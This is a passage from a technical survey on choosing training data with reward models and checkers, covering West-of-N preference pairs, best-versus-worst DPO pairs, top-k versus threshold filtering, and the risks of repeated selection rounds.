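West-of-N is a form of self-training, in which one model labels new data and another learns from the labels:

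1. Train a base preference model on human comparisons.
2. For each unlabelled prompt, sample N responses from the language model.
3. Use the base model to find the best and worst of them, and label the best as preferred.
4. Train a new reward model on an equal mix of human comparisons and new pairs.

Pace and colleagues used N = 64. Their base model compares two responses at a time, so they ran an elimination tournament that started with 32 random pairs and continued until one winner and one loser remained. The new reward model scores each response separately, as reinforcement learning requires.

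One of their tests used 11-billion-parameter models and TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with human comparisons of summaries. They trained the base model on half of the comparisons and used the prompts from the other half to generate the new pairs. In the table, accuracy is how often the reward model agreed with held-out human choices. The win rate is how often a separate preference model preferred the reward model's pick from 64 summaries to a single sample.

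| Training data | Accuracy | Win rate of best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the human comparisons | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| The same, plus ordinary pairs of two samples | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| The same, plus best versus random | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| The same, plus best versus worst | 72.5% | 90.4% |

Only the best-versus-worst pairs raised accuracy. Their gain of 1.6 points is larger than the roughly one point that Pace and colleagues cite for doubling the human data.

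Some of this gain probably comes from the labelling model. The new reward model only matched the pairwise base model's 72.5% accuracy, and Pace and colleagues found smaller gains when the labelling model scored each response separately. But labelling ordinary pairs lowered accuracy, so the choice of pairs matters too.

### Why a wide gap reduces label errors

In the Gaussian model from earlier sections, suppose two responses differ in score by D. Their expected difference in quality is ρD, and the variance of that difference is 2(1 − ρ)σ_q². The higher-scored response is therefore truly better with probability

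Φ( ρD / (σ_q √(2(1 − ρ))) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. With ρ = 0.5 and σ_q = 1, this is 69% for a gap of 1, 93% for a gap of 3 and 99% for a gap of 5. The gap between best and worst grows with N, so label errors become rare. The last column of the next table adds the familiar 2% of candidates that have a true quality of −2 but score 5.

| N | Wrong labels, Gaussian error only | Wrong labels, with 2% bad responses |
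|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 28% |
| 4 | 11% | 17% |
| 8 | 4% | 17% |
| 16 | 1.4% | 24% |
| 64 | 0.1% | 49% |

At N = 64, a bad response ranks first on 73% of prompts. The lowest-scored response averages about −1.7 in quality and is usually still better than −2, so about half the labels are wrong. A reward model retrained on these pairs would learn to favour the fault even more.

Pace and colleagues had GPT-4 judge their pairs and found that the labels kept getting more accurate as N increased to 64. They had thought that a large N might exploit errors in the base model, but saw no sign of this. Their base model therefore probably had no common error of this kind, unless GPT-4 shared it.

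Label errors don't fully explain their results. In the Gaussian model, about 9% of best-versus-random labels are wrong at N = 64, compared with 25% for ordinary pairs, yet the best-versus-random pairs gave the less accurate reward model. That reward model was still better at picking the best of 64. One possible reason is that every best-versus-random pair contained a top-ranked response, so few of them compared two ordinary ones.

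### Filtering the pairs and repeating the method

Pace and colleagues also tried two filters, choosing the cutoffs by validation performance. The confidence filter keeps a pair only if the base model assigns a high enough probability to the best response beating the worst. It improved accuracy and the best-of-64 picks. The likelihood filter removes pairs whose responses have the lowest combined probability under the language model, because extreme responses can be unlike what the model normally writes. It raised accuracy less than the confidence filter did but led to better best-of-64 picks.

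Earlier research found that filtering human comparisons by confidence made reward models worse. Pace and colleagues suggest that the filter left too little human data, whereas they could generate as many new pairs as they needed. Human labels on close comparisons may also provide information that a model's guesses do not.

When the reward model has a systematic fault, a confidence filter can raise the share of pairs whose chosen response is bad. In the 2% example with N = 16, that share is 28% before filtering. The bad pairs tend to have the widest gaps, so keeping only the quarter of pairs with the widest gaps raises the share to nearly 90%. A developer should read some of the most confident pairs before using such a filter.

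Pace and colleagues also ran the method repeatedly. After reinforcement learning, they sampled new responses from the updated language model, labelled them with the latest reward model and trained the next one. Repeating the method lowered the reward model's accuracy on the human comparisons but improved its best-of-N picks. They attribute this to the new pairs being more like the responses the reward model now has to score than the human comparisons are. Accuracy on the human comparisons would also fall if the reward model were drifting away from human preferences, so a developer who repeats the method needs new human judgements of current responses to tell which explanation applies.

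### What the accuracy guarantee assumes

Pace and colleagues also prove a guarantee for the labels. Let P*(a ≻ b) be the true probability that response a is preferred to b, and let P_θ(a ≻ b) be the base model's estimate. If the two never differ by more than ε for any pair, then as N grows without limit, a West-of-N pair is correctly labelled with probability at least 1 − 2ε. The proof combines three inequalities, where a and b are any two responses to the prompt:

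1. P*(best ≻ worst) ≥ P_θ(best ≻ worst) − ε, by the error assumption.
2. P_θ(best ≻ worst) ≥ P_θ(a ≻ b), because with unlimited samples no pair has a higher estimate than the selected one.
3. P_θ(a ≻ b) ≥ P*(a ≻ b) − ε, by the error assumption again.

Together they give P*(best ≻ worst) ≥ P*(a ≻ b) − 2ε. The last step of the proof assumes that the maximum of P*(a ≻ b) is 1, so with ε = 0.05, at least 90% of labels are correct.

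That last step requires every prompt to have a pair whose true preference is certain or nearly certain. If labellers would agree only 80% of the time on the clearest pair, the guarantee with ε = 0.05 drops to 70%. Agreement could easily be that low on prompts where all of the model's responses are about equally good.

The error assumption is harder to satisfy, because ε is the largest error on any pair and reward models are least reliable on extreme responses. In the 2% example, a bad response might be paired with an ordinary one whose score and quality are both 0. If the Bradley-Terry formula converts both scores and qualities into preferences, the base model predicts a 99% chance that the bad response wins, while the true chance is 12%. So ε is at least 0.87 and the guaranteed probability is negative, even though this reward model orders 72% of random pairs correctly.

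A small average error is not enough either. There are 2,016 possible pairs among 64 responses, and picking the pair with the highest estimate can raise the expected error to as much as 2,016 times the average for a random pair. The theorem is therefore a reason to expect good labels from a reward model without serious faults, but a developer can't use it to show that a particular reward model is free of them.

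### Training the language model on best and worst samples

Many developers skip the second reward model and use the pairs to train the language model with DPO. For example, *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes sampling four responses per prompt, scoring them with another language model and pairing the best with the worst. The developers dropped pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, to limit the effect of length bias.

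The best and worst of four responses are rarely extreme. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested choosing pairs from many more responses. The researchers trained two Llama-3-8B models and two Mistral-7B models on prompts from the public preference dataset UltraFeedback, with ArmoRM as the reward model. They evaluated the trained models on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares answers to 805 questions with those of a reference model. The win rates below include AlpacaEval 2's correction for answer length.

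As the number of samples rose from 5 to 200, pairing the highest-scored response with the lowest gave no steady improvement and often made the model worse. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate was 45.2% with 5 samples, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400.

Xiao and colleagues then drew 200 responses per prompt and selected seven: the highest-scored, the lowest-scored, and those closest to the mean score μ and to one and two standard deviations σ on either side of it. They trained a separate model on each of the 21 possible pairings. The best pairing in most cases was μ + 2σ versus μ − 2σ. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it reached 48.18%, about 3 points more than the best and worst of five responses. A pair with a narrower gap, μ + 2σ versus μ + σ, reached only 34.63%, still well above the starting model's 23.75%.

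They repeated 11 of the pairings with 400 responses per prompt:

| Rejected response | Win rate, highest-scored response chosen | Win rate, μ + 2σ chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-scored | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| μ − 2σ | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| μ − σ | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| μ | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| μ + σ | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| μ + 2σ | 28.4% | |

Rejected responses that scored between μ − 2σ and the mean μ worked fairly well. The win rate dropped sharply only when the rejected response had the lowest score or scored close to the chosen one.

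Xiao and colleagues' final recipe pairs the highest-scored of all N responses with the lowest-scored of five random ones. With this recipe, increasing N from 5 to 200 improved all four models, though Llama-3-8B-Instruct dropped slightly after N = 100. They intended the lowest of five to stand in for μ − 2σ. With Gaussian scores it averages only μ − 1.2σ, but judging by the table, the difference seems to matter little.

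### Noisy scores or overly easy pairs?

The lowest-scored response could be a poor choice because its score is wrong, or because it is so bad that the model learns little from rejecting it. Random scoring error can't explain the result, since a wider gap between the two scores makes the preference label more reliable.

The problem came mainly from using the lowest-scored response as the rejected one. Replacing it with the response at μ − 2σ, while still choosing the highest-scored response, added 5 points at 200 samples and 7 at 400. If overrated responses at the top were the main cause, replacing the highest-scored response with the one at μ + 2σ should also have helped substantially. With μ − 2σ as the rejected response, that change made almost no difference at 200 samples (48.1% and 48.2%) and added 1.6 points at 400. However, the judge was a language model that may share some of ArmoRM's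 errors, so the test could have missed overrated responses.

Xiao and colleagues attribute the weaker result to pairs that are too easy. Training on the highest- and lowest-scoring samples gave the lowest training loss but not the best model, which suggests overfitting. They also argue that the score gap grows roughly as 2σ√(2 log N), so the loss on each pair gets close to zero and leaves little to learn. But the DPO loss doesn't include the reward model's scores, so the argument holds only if the model being trained quickly learns to separate pairs with a wide score gap, as the low training loss suggests it did.

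An experiment with verified labels shows that easy pairs are not always worse. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on programming problems. Each pair combined a stronger model's correct solution with one that failed at least one test. In all 18 combinations, wrong solutions from a smaller model gave better results than the trained model's own, which were often near misses. For the 14-billion-parameter model, replacing its own failures with those of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model raised the success rate from 59.7% to 63.3%.

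The rejected response did have to resemble an attempt at the task. Wrong solutions to other problems still worked better as rejected responses than gibberish of the same length, even after the researchers shuffled the tokens in those solutions. Training with gibberish as the rejected response did little more than further training on the correct solutions alone.

This may explain the results of Xiao and colleagues. The lowest-scored of 200 responses may be closer to gibberish than to a weak attempt, with text that breaks off, repeats itself or switches language. Neither paper tested this, but a developer can check by reading about 50 of the lowest-scored responses. If many are good, the reward model is underrating something and the labels are wrong. If most are broken, the labels are right but the model learns little from the pairs, and a rejected response closer to the mean score will probably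 work better.

### How hard best-versus-worst pairs push the model

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that the quality of the chosen response matters most. Results changed little when they varied only the rejected responses, but improved consistently when the chosen responses were better. This fits the middle of the table above, where changing the rejected response from μ − 2σ to μ lowered results by at most 4 points, but it does not fit the table's extremes.

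They also derive the distribution that minimises the DPO loss. If chosen responses come from π_w and rejected ones independently from π_l, it is

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · ( π_w(y | x) / π_l(y | x) )^(1/β).

If the chosen response is the best of N, the rejected one is a random sample and β = 1, the formula gives exactly the best-of-N distribution. If the rejected response is instead the worst of N, a response at score quantile u has density N(1 − u)^(N−1) under π_l, relative to the original model. The ratio in the formula becomes (u / (1 − u))^(N−1), which grows without limit as u approaches 1. If all responses start out equally likely, with N = 16 and β = 1, the highest-scored response ends up about 65,000 times as likely as the second-highest. A smaller β, such as the 0.01 to 0.1 that Xiao and colleagues used, widens this gap further.

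Real training stops far short of this limit, and the best and worst of the same N samples are not quite independent. But the formula shows that best-versus-worst pairs push the model towards the highest scores much harder than imitating best-of-N does. If the highest-scored responses are overrated, a developer needs to restrict the amount of DPO training, because the loss keeps falling as the model moves further towards them.

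### How many candidates to draw for each pair

In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) find that N has two opposing effects on a reward model trained on the pairs.

A larger N widens the margins between the scores the reward model learns. If the rejected response is an independent random sample, then with unlimited data and many possible responses, the learned score of a response at quantile F is (N − 1) log F plus a constant. The scores of responses at the 60th and 50th percentiles differ by 0.18 at N = 2 and by 2.7 at N = 16. If the rejected response is instead the worst of another N samples, the differences are 0.41 and 6.1. Limited data makes the learned scores inexact, and wider margins make these errors less likely to reverse the order of two responses.

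A larger N also leaves fewer comparisons between middling responses. The best and worst of N responses both fall in the middle half of the score distribution only if all N do, which happens for 25% of pairs at N = 2, 6% at N = 4 and about one in 65,000 at N = 16. Training a reward model on such pairs teaches it how the extremes compare but provides little direct evidence about ordinary responses.

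In a synthetic experiment, a large N worked better with few pairs and a small N worked better with many. With 131,072 pairs, N = 2 was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than N = 8. Pukdee and colleagues then used real prompts from UltraFeedback and responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A larger N again helped when there were few pairs, and its advantage faded as the number of pairs grew, but N = 2 never became more accurate. Training on 2,048 pairs at N = 16, which requires 32,768 responses, gave the same accuracy as training on 8,192 pairs at N = 2, which requires 16,384. Best-versus-worst pairs worked better than best-versus-random pairs in small datasets and about equally well in large ones.

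Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a large N when labels are scarce, for instance because people must choose the best response, and a small N when labels are easy to get and generating responses takes most of the resources. In reward-filtered self-training, a reward model supplies all the labels, so the second case is more common.

The mix of candidates also affects the reward model's accuracy. On a safety dataset, including more low-scoring responses raised accuracy, while including more high-scoring ones lowered it. The researchers' explanation is that safety depends on telling harmful responses from acceptable ones, so the candidates should include many of intermediate quality.

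The analysis assumes that labels contain no errors, and in the real-data experiment one reward model defined the correct answers for both training and testing. Random scoring error strengthens the case for a larger N, because in the Gaussian model a quarter of labels are wrong at N = 2, compared with 1.4% at N = 16. Rare overrated responses are a reason to keep N small. In the 2% example, wrong labels are least common at N = 4 to 8, and N = 4 still gives some comparisons between middling responses. A developer who knows little about the reward model's errors could reasonably start with four or five candidates, as the developers of LLM-jp-4 did.

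### Minimum gaps and other ways to choose pairs

A developer can also keep N the same and drop pairs whose scores are too close. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divided UltraFeedback into three groups by score gap and ran DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. Pairs with wider gaps produced better models. When two responses are very similar, DPO can lower the probability of both, including the better one.

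Pairs with small gaps were still useful for ordinary fine-tuning on the better response. Pang and colleagues therefore used DPO for pairs with a gap of at least 0.5, then fine-tuned on the better responses from the remaining pairs. This worked better than using DPO for all pairs. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) describes a more gradual approach that keeps all pairs but aims for a smaller separation when the score gap is small, because those labels are more likely to be wrong.

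The exact cutoff for the score gap may not matter much. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) studied a DPO-based method in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* that adds a stronger model's response to the candidates for each prompt. Varying the minimum score gap from 1 to 5 changed the win rate by at most 2.4 points, and varying the number of samples from 1 to 7 changed it by at most 2.1. Changes such as removing the stronger model's responses lowered the win rate by 6 to 10 points. Each result comes from a single run, so differences of 2 points could be chance. The runs were made in 2024, and GPT-4o both scored the training data and judged the results.

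*DCRM* (2025) considers every pair among the candidates and favours those whose score gap is large relative to how different the two responses are. Such pairs contain fewer irrelevant differences for the model to learn from.

*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) recommends pairs with a small gap in DPO's implicit reward, β log(π / π_ref), which measures how far training has changed the language model's own probabilities. It reports better results than selecting by score margin. Such pairs can still have a wide score gap, because the reward model may score one response much higher before the language model has learned to favor it. With noisy scores, a pair may also have a small implicit gap because its label is wrong, so this filter could select mislabeled pairs.

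Careful selection doesn't always beat random selection. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) generated responses throughout DPO training and had a judge model label some of the pairs. It compared random pairs with pairs that had a large implicit reward gap, taken from the prompts on which the model was most uncertain. For models with up to 7 billion parameters, the selected pairs gave little or no improvement in win rate over random pairs, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long. Selection did prevent some severe losses of ability in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model.

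The quality of the judge mattered more. With a small, weak judge, win rates often exceeded 90%, but accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than 10 points in some runs.

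## When looser selection gives a better model

Looser selection helps when the responses it adds are about as good as those a stricter rule would keep, and it hurts when many of them are wrong. Experiments that test the trained models on held-out tasks support both claims. But most of these experiments select with a correctness check or use responses from a stronger teacher model, so they are only partial evidence about noisy reward models.

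### Choosing at random among acceptable responses

Qiao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generalist Data-Analytic Agents*, trained a model to answer questions about data files by writing and running code. For each question, DeepSeek-V3.1 produced three trajectories, which are complete records of its reasoning, code and results. GPT-4o-mini then checked whether the final answers agreed and, if they did, picked the most concise and accurate trajectory. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on four versions of the data:

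- the judge's pick for each question with agreeing answers
- a random trajectory for each of those questions
- every trajectory for those questions
- every trajectory for all questions, whether or not the answers agreed

The random trajectory worked about as well as the judge's pick on two of the three benchmarks and clearly better on the third, DABench. Keeping every agreeing trajectory gave the best results on all three. Dropping the agreement check gave the worst results, even though that version had the most data.

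The judge model that selected the training samples also graded the trained models' answers. Any bias in its grades would more likely have favoured the model trained on its own selections, so such bias is unlikely to explain why random selection did so well.

The Gaussian model from earlier sections predicts a result like this. If quality and scoring error both have variance 1, ρ is 0.5 and the best-scored of three responses is on average 0.60 better than a random one. If a check then removes the wrong answers and reduces the variance of quality to 0.1, while the scoring error stays the same, ρ falls to 0.09 and the gain to 0.08. The gain shrinks because the remaining responses differ little in quality.

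Qiao and colleagues suggest another reason: the judge's preferences made the trajectories too similar in style. They point to the share of tasks that the trained model solved at least once in three attempts, where random selection matched or beat the judge's pick on all three benchmarks. This evidence is indirect, because a model could also do well on this measure by being more accurate rather than more varied.

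Keeping every agreeing trajectory also gave the model up to three times as much data, and the researchers say they can't rule out the extra data as the cause of the improvement. Extra answers to the same question can help at least as much as answers to new questions. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) built training sets of 31,600 answers to science questions, with 1, 4 or 16 answers per question, so the set with 16 covered only about 2,000 questions. With duplicate questions removed, the trained models averaged 35.0, 35.8 and 36.2 respectively on a set of reasoning benchmarks, with standard errors of about 0.5.

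Two studies that selected whole training examples, rather than responses to a given prompt, also found random selection hard to beat. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) compared training on only the highest-scored examples with training on an even mix of high-scored and random ones. The mix gave a lower test loss in three of five instruction-tuning set-ups. *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) tested five ways of selecting examples by difficulty and found that a random subset was always competitive and often the best.

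### Filters that remove useful examples

Guha and colleagues also tested whether filtering answers improves a reasoning model. They had DeepSeek-R1 write 63,200 answers, applied a filter, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 of the answers that remained. These are the results for answers to mathematics questions:

| Filter | Examples | All benchmarks | Mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
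| None | 63,200 | 41.9 | 65.6 |
| Random half | 31,600 | 41.6 | 64.8 |
| Shortest answers | 31,600 | 41.1 | 63.7 |
| English answers only | 31,600 | 41.1 | 63.1 |
| Answers that GPT verified | 31,600 | 40.0 | 61.4 |
| No long paragraphs | 31,600 | 38.0 | 64.5 |

Training on the verified answers gave a mathematics score 3.4 points lower than training on the random half. The number of examples can't explain this, because both sets had 31,600 and doubling the unfiltered data added only 0.8 points. One possible explanation is that verification removed answers to the hardest questions, which DeepSeek-R1 most often gets wrong. Another is that long reasoning may contain many useful steps even when the final answer is wrong. The loss could be smaller than it looks, because the standard errors of about 1 point on the mathematics scores include variation between repeated tests of the same model but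 not between training runs.

No answer filter clearly beat training on all the answers in mathematics, programming or science, and the final dataset of 1.2 million examples used none. Selecting questions by difficulty or by the length of a model's answers was more useful, improving results over random selection by 4% for mathematics and 6% for programming.

Filtering programs with automatically written tests didn't help either. GPT-4o-mini wrote a test for each Python answer. The researchers then trained one model on 16,000 examples that passed the filter and another on 16,000 random ones. The model trained on filtered data scored lower on all three programming benchmarks, including LiveCodeBench (36.0 compared with 38.5). Faulty tests may have rejected correct programs and accepted wrong ones.

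The effect of verification may depend on the model being trained. On an earlier version of the dataset, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 45.0 without verification and 41.9 with it, while a 32-billion-parameter model averaged 62.1 without and 64.5 with it. The unverified data presumably had more examples, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the number of examples from the effect of which ones were kept.

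#### Losing data when the scores are right

Strict selection can discard useful examples even when the scores are accurate. Percentile behaviour cloning is a common baseline in offline reinforcement learning, which trains an agent on recorded behaviour. *Dataset Distillation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines it as training the agent to imitate only the best x% of the data by outcome, where the developer chooses x.

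*Real World Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realistic Data Source* (2022) compared imitating all trajectories with imitating only the best ones on physical robots. On the hardest task, using all the trajectories scored 0.818, the best 90% and the best 70% both scored 0.789, and the best 50% scored 0.723. On three easier tasks, keeping the best 90% scored 0.02 to 0.04 below using everything. Each difference is small compared with the variation in the results, but the full dataset scored higher in all six comparisons. The trajectories' own scores measured how well the robot had actually done, so errors in a reward model can't explain the differences. Most of the trajectories were already good, so there was little to gain from removing the worst.

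#### Filtering problems instead of responses

*R3S* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-1.7B to reason about mathematics problems in five languages other than English, and found that an intermediate cutoff worked best. Part of the training rewarded the model for translating a problem well enough that it could still solve it. This part used only problems that the model had solved in English in at least a share θ of six attempts, where θ is the cutoff. The cutoff filters problems, not responses, so it most resembles the way a threshold drops prompts on which the model does badly.

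| θ | Correct translations wrongly given no reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.3% | 44.1% |
| 1/6 | 9.3% | 46.6% |
| 1/3 | 5.2% | 47.4% |
| 1/2 | 3.8% | 45.3% |

Raising the threshold from one third to one half made the rewards more reliable but the model worse. The researchers attribute the worse model to having too few problems left to train on.

The gain from the filter is probably smaller than it looks in the table. The 44.1% matches the score of a version that lacked both the filter and a separate technique for giving the model hints. With the hints but no filter, the model scored 46.5%. Compared with that score, filtering with a θ of one third added 0.9 points, and filtering with a θ of one half lowered the score.

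### When strict selection wins

*The Verifier is the Curriculum* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence for strict selection. After light training on programming problems, Qwen3-4B solved 20.4% of 470 held-out problems on the first attempt. It then wrote eight programs for each of 1,500 training problems. The researchers used three different rules to select training sets of 1,300 programs each, then trained on each set with the same recipe and eight random seeds.

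| Programs kept | Change in held-out success, in points |
|---|---|
| Passed every test | +5.2 |
| Passed at least half of the tests, but not all | +2.1 |
| Had valid syntax, but did not pass every test | −0.1 |

The two looser sets contained no fully correct programs, but a real lenient filter would admit those too. When the researchers allowed any program that passed at least half of the tests, including fully correct ones, the strict rule led by about 1 point and still won with every seed.

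In another test, they kept the problems and the number of programs fixed and varied only the share of programs that were correct:

| Correct programs in the data | Gain over the starting model, in points |
|---|---|
| 100% | 7.4 |
| 75% | 5.4 |
| 50% | 3.6 |
| 25% | 1.9 |

The gain depended on how wrong the bad examples were as well as how many there were. It was nearly proportional to the share of correct programs, but incorrect programs that passed at least half of the tests still added 2.1 points, where strict proportionality would predict none.

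Differences in the tests and in the quality of the responses before filtering probably explain why these results seem to contradict those of Guha and colleagues, though neither study varied these factors. The 4-billion-parameter model got most programs wrong, so keeping only correct ones changed the data a lot. DeepSeek-R1 is much stronger than the model it was teaching, so a filter had fewer errors to remove. Zhou and colleagues also used tests from an established benchmark, not ones written by a language model for the study.

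A smaller result also favours strictness. *SAFE* (2026) trained a model to check the reasoning in answers to questions that require several facts. Adding 5,300 examples that had failed verification lowered average accuracy by 2.6 points. Evidence from reinforcement learning on programming problems is less clear. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) found that a checker could recognise a high share of correct programs and still give poor training rewards. Fewer of the programs it accepted were correct than with a larger checker, but each checker was used in only one training run, so we can't tell whether that was the cause.

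#### Wrong acceptances cost more than wrong rejections

A strict rule also rejects good responses, but this did almost no harm in the programming experiments. Zhou and colleagues hid three quarters of the correct programs for every problem and filled the training set from the rest, which lowered held-out success by 0.03 points. Admitting wrong programs at a rate of one quarter lowered it by 1.58 points. A developer who fine-tunes only on kept responses is therefore better off with a checker that rarely accepts wrong answers, as long as enough correct ones survive.

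Figures from Gupta and Joshi show how much this can matter. One reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The general language model mentioned earlier, which accepted 33.6% of wrong answers, rejected only 16.2% of correct ones. If the model being trained is right 20% of the time, 1,000 answers would give these training sets:

| Checker | Correct answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Wrong share |
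|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B-RM | 122 | 16 | 12% |
| General language model | 168 | 269 | 62% |

The error rates come from different test sets, so the comparison is only approximate. The general model produces more correct answers, but they are mixed in with many wrong ones.

This advice doesn't apply to methods that also train against rejected responses. When Zhou and colleagues used the reinforcement-learning method GRPO, rejecting correct programs made the model less likely to generate them.

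### More candidates and more training can exploit the same error

If a checker has a systematic weakness, drawing more candidates gives it more chances to accept a wrong answer. Rao and colleagues tested how this affects preference training. They drew N solutions to each mathematics problem, paired the one the checker scored highest with a random failed one, and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on these pairs with DPO. Before training, the model averaged 17.9 on five mathematics benchmarks.

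| N | Training pairs | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,246 | 21.7 |
| 4 | 9,692 | 21.1 |
| 8 | 13,224 | 20.6 |
| 16 | 16,241 | 20.7 |

Going from 2 to 16 candidates tripled the number of pairs and took five times as long, but the score fell by 1 point. The drop is small given the reported variation of 0.3 to 0.8 points, but there is no sign of the improvement expected from more data. The extra pairs came from problems the model rarely solved, where human experts had found many more wrong answers among the accepted ones. Rao and colleagues also offer an explanation that doesn't depend on checker errors. A solution found only once in N attempts is unlikely under the current model, so learning it requires a larger change to the model, and the size of that change grows roughly with log N. The experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

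More training steps can have a similar effect. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied rewards based on self-certainty, which measures how confident a model is in each token it writes. Confident answers are often correct, but a model can learn to be confident and wrong. The study used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems, sampling eight responses to each.

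Accuracy peaked at 75.9% when only the two most confident responses earned a reward, compared with 73.4% when every response earned a reward equal to its average confidence. The top-2 version's accuracy fell to 65.5% by step 40 and ended at 6.1%. Keeping the average-confidence reward but ignoring 10%, 20% or 40% of responses at random gave peaks of about 73% and final accuracies of 0%, 3.1% and 15.1%, respectively.

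Random discarding didn't correct the error, because the remaining responses still received higher rewards for being confident. The comparison also depended on when training stopped. The top-2 rule beat 40% random discarding when each was measured at its best checkpoint, but lost to it at the end of training. A single round of filtered fine-tuning should be much less prone to this kind of collapse.

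### Equal sampling cost, equal examples or equal training steps

Top-4 selection keeps four times as many examples as top-1 from the same candidates. A fair comparison could give both rules the same candidates, the same number of kept examples or the same number of training steps, and this choice can affect which rule produces the better model.

For example, suppose there are 10,000 prompts with 16 candidates each. Under the Gaussian model, top-1 keeps responses with a mean quality of 1.25, and top-4 keeps responses with a mean of 0.85. Suppose also that the trained model's quality is the mean quality of its data minus 100/√n, where n is the number of different examples it was trained on. This formula is invented, but it is realistic in that each additional example helps less.

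| What the two runs share | Top-1 | Top-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 160,000 candidates, training once on everything kept | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 10,000 kept examples | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| Enough training steps for 10,000 examples | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| Enough training steps for 40,000 examples | 0.25 | 0.35 |

Top-4 selection gives a better model than top-1 when both select from the same candidates and the model trains on every sample kept, but top-1 is better when both provide the same number of training examples. Comparing them at a fixed number of training steps doesn't show which is better, because a short run never reaches most of the top-4 data, while a long run repeats each top-1 example four times.

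The formula assumes that repeating an example has no effect, but repetition can help a model that has trained too little or harm one that has started to memorise. In another experiment by Zhou and colleagues, a 14-billion-parameter model learned to write complete video-game projects. Adding 67 exact copies of existing training projects lowered the share of its new projects that launched without errors from 8.8% to 5.6%. Adding 67 different projects that the model had written itself, and that launched without errors, raised the share to 13.6%. Adding only eight such projects raised it to 11.3%.

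Loose rules tend to do better when the rules are compared at the same amount of sampling, because they keep more data, while strict rules tend to do better when the training sets are the same size, because their data is better. The robot experiments and the gain from keeping every agreeing trajectory come from comparisons with equal sampling, and the main programming experiments compare training sets of equal size. Results that go against these tendencies are stronger evidence. In *OpenThoughts*, a random half of the answers beat the same number of verified ones. In *SAFE*, the smaller verified set beat the larger unverified one. Zhou and colleagues found that strict selection from 8 programs per problem beat looser selection from 32.

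If a project is limited mainly by generating and scoring responses, the developer should compare the two rules on the same candidates. To learn whether the scores are useful, the developer should add a random control like the one in Lambert's code, drawn from the responses that a looser rule would keep. In both cases, it helps to test several checkpoints of each model and repeat the training with different random seeds.

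### Conditions that favour each rule

None of these experiments compares top-1, top-k and threshold selection using the same noisy reward model, and few studies vary k alone. The advice on choosing between top-1 and top-k is therefore based mostly on the model of errors, although experiments do support the advice on when to filter strictly by correctness.

| Situation | Rule it favours | Basis |
|---|---|---|
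| The model is usually wrong, and a check rarely accepts wrong answers | Strict threshold | Experiment: Zhou and colleagues |
| Several responses pass a good check, and the scores hardly distinguish them | Keep all of them, or choose at random | Experiment: Qiao and colleagues, with a teacher model's responses |
| Most responses are already good, and the check is unreliable | Little or no filtering | Experiment: Guha and colleagues, though a larger model gave the opposite result |
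| The check accepts many wrong answers on hard prompts | Fewer candidates per prompt | Experiment: Rao and colleagues, with a small difference |
| Judged quality keeps rising up to the highest-scored response | Top-1 | Model of errors |
| A few bad responses outscore nearly all the others | Top-2 or top-3 | Model of errors |
| Many responses share a fault that the scores reward | None of the three until the score is corrected | Model of errors, supported by the translation experiments |
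| Some prompts draw only bad responses | Threshold, or a minimum score added to top-1 or top-k | Model of errors |

For preference pairs, experiments by Xiao and colleagues support choosing a rejected response that scores below average but is not the worst of a large sample. Human ratings of ReST's translations are another reason to be cautious about strict selection, because the reward model scored the most heavily trained version highest but the human raters did not.

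## Repeating the selection: signs of failure, corrections and when to stop

In a second round, the candidates come from a model already trained on the reward model's mistakes, so any fault the scores favoured is more common than in the first round. The reward model must also score responses that are less like those it was trained on. Errors therefore compound, as in the best-of-2 example, and a reward model that is good enough for one round may be too weak for three.

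Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained reward models on the same data with different random seeds. The reward models had almost identical accuracy on ordinary responses. But as reinforcement learning changed the language model, they increasingly disagreed about how to rank its responses, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

Part of such a decline can be harmless, because selection leaves responses that are more alike and so harder to rank. In the earlier Gaussian example (ρ = 0.5), suppose the trained model exactly reproduces the distribution of best-of-16 responses. The correlation between score and quality then falls from 0.71 to 0.48, although the reward model hasn't changed. A second round of best-of-16 would raise mean quality by 0.75, compared with 1.25 in the first. Gains therefore normally shrink in later rounds, even when nothing is wrong.

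### Where repeated selection leads

#### Training only on selected samples

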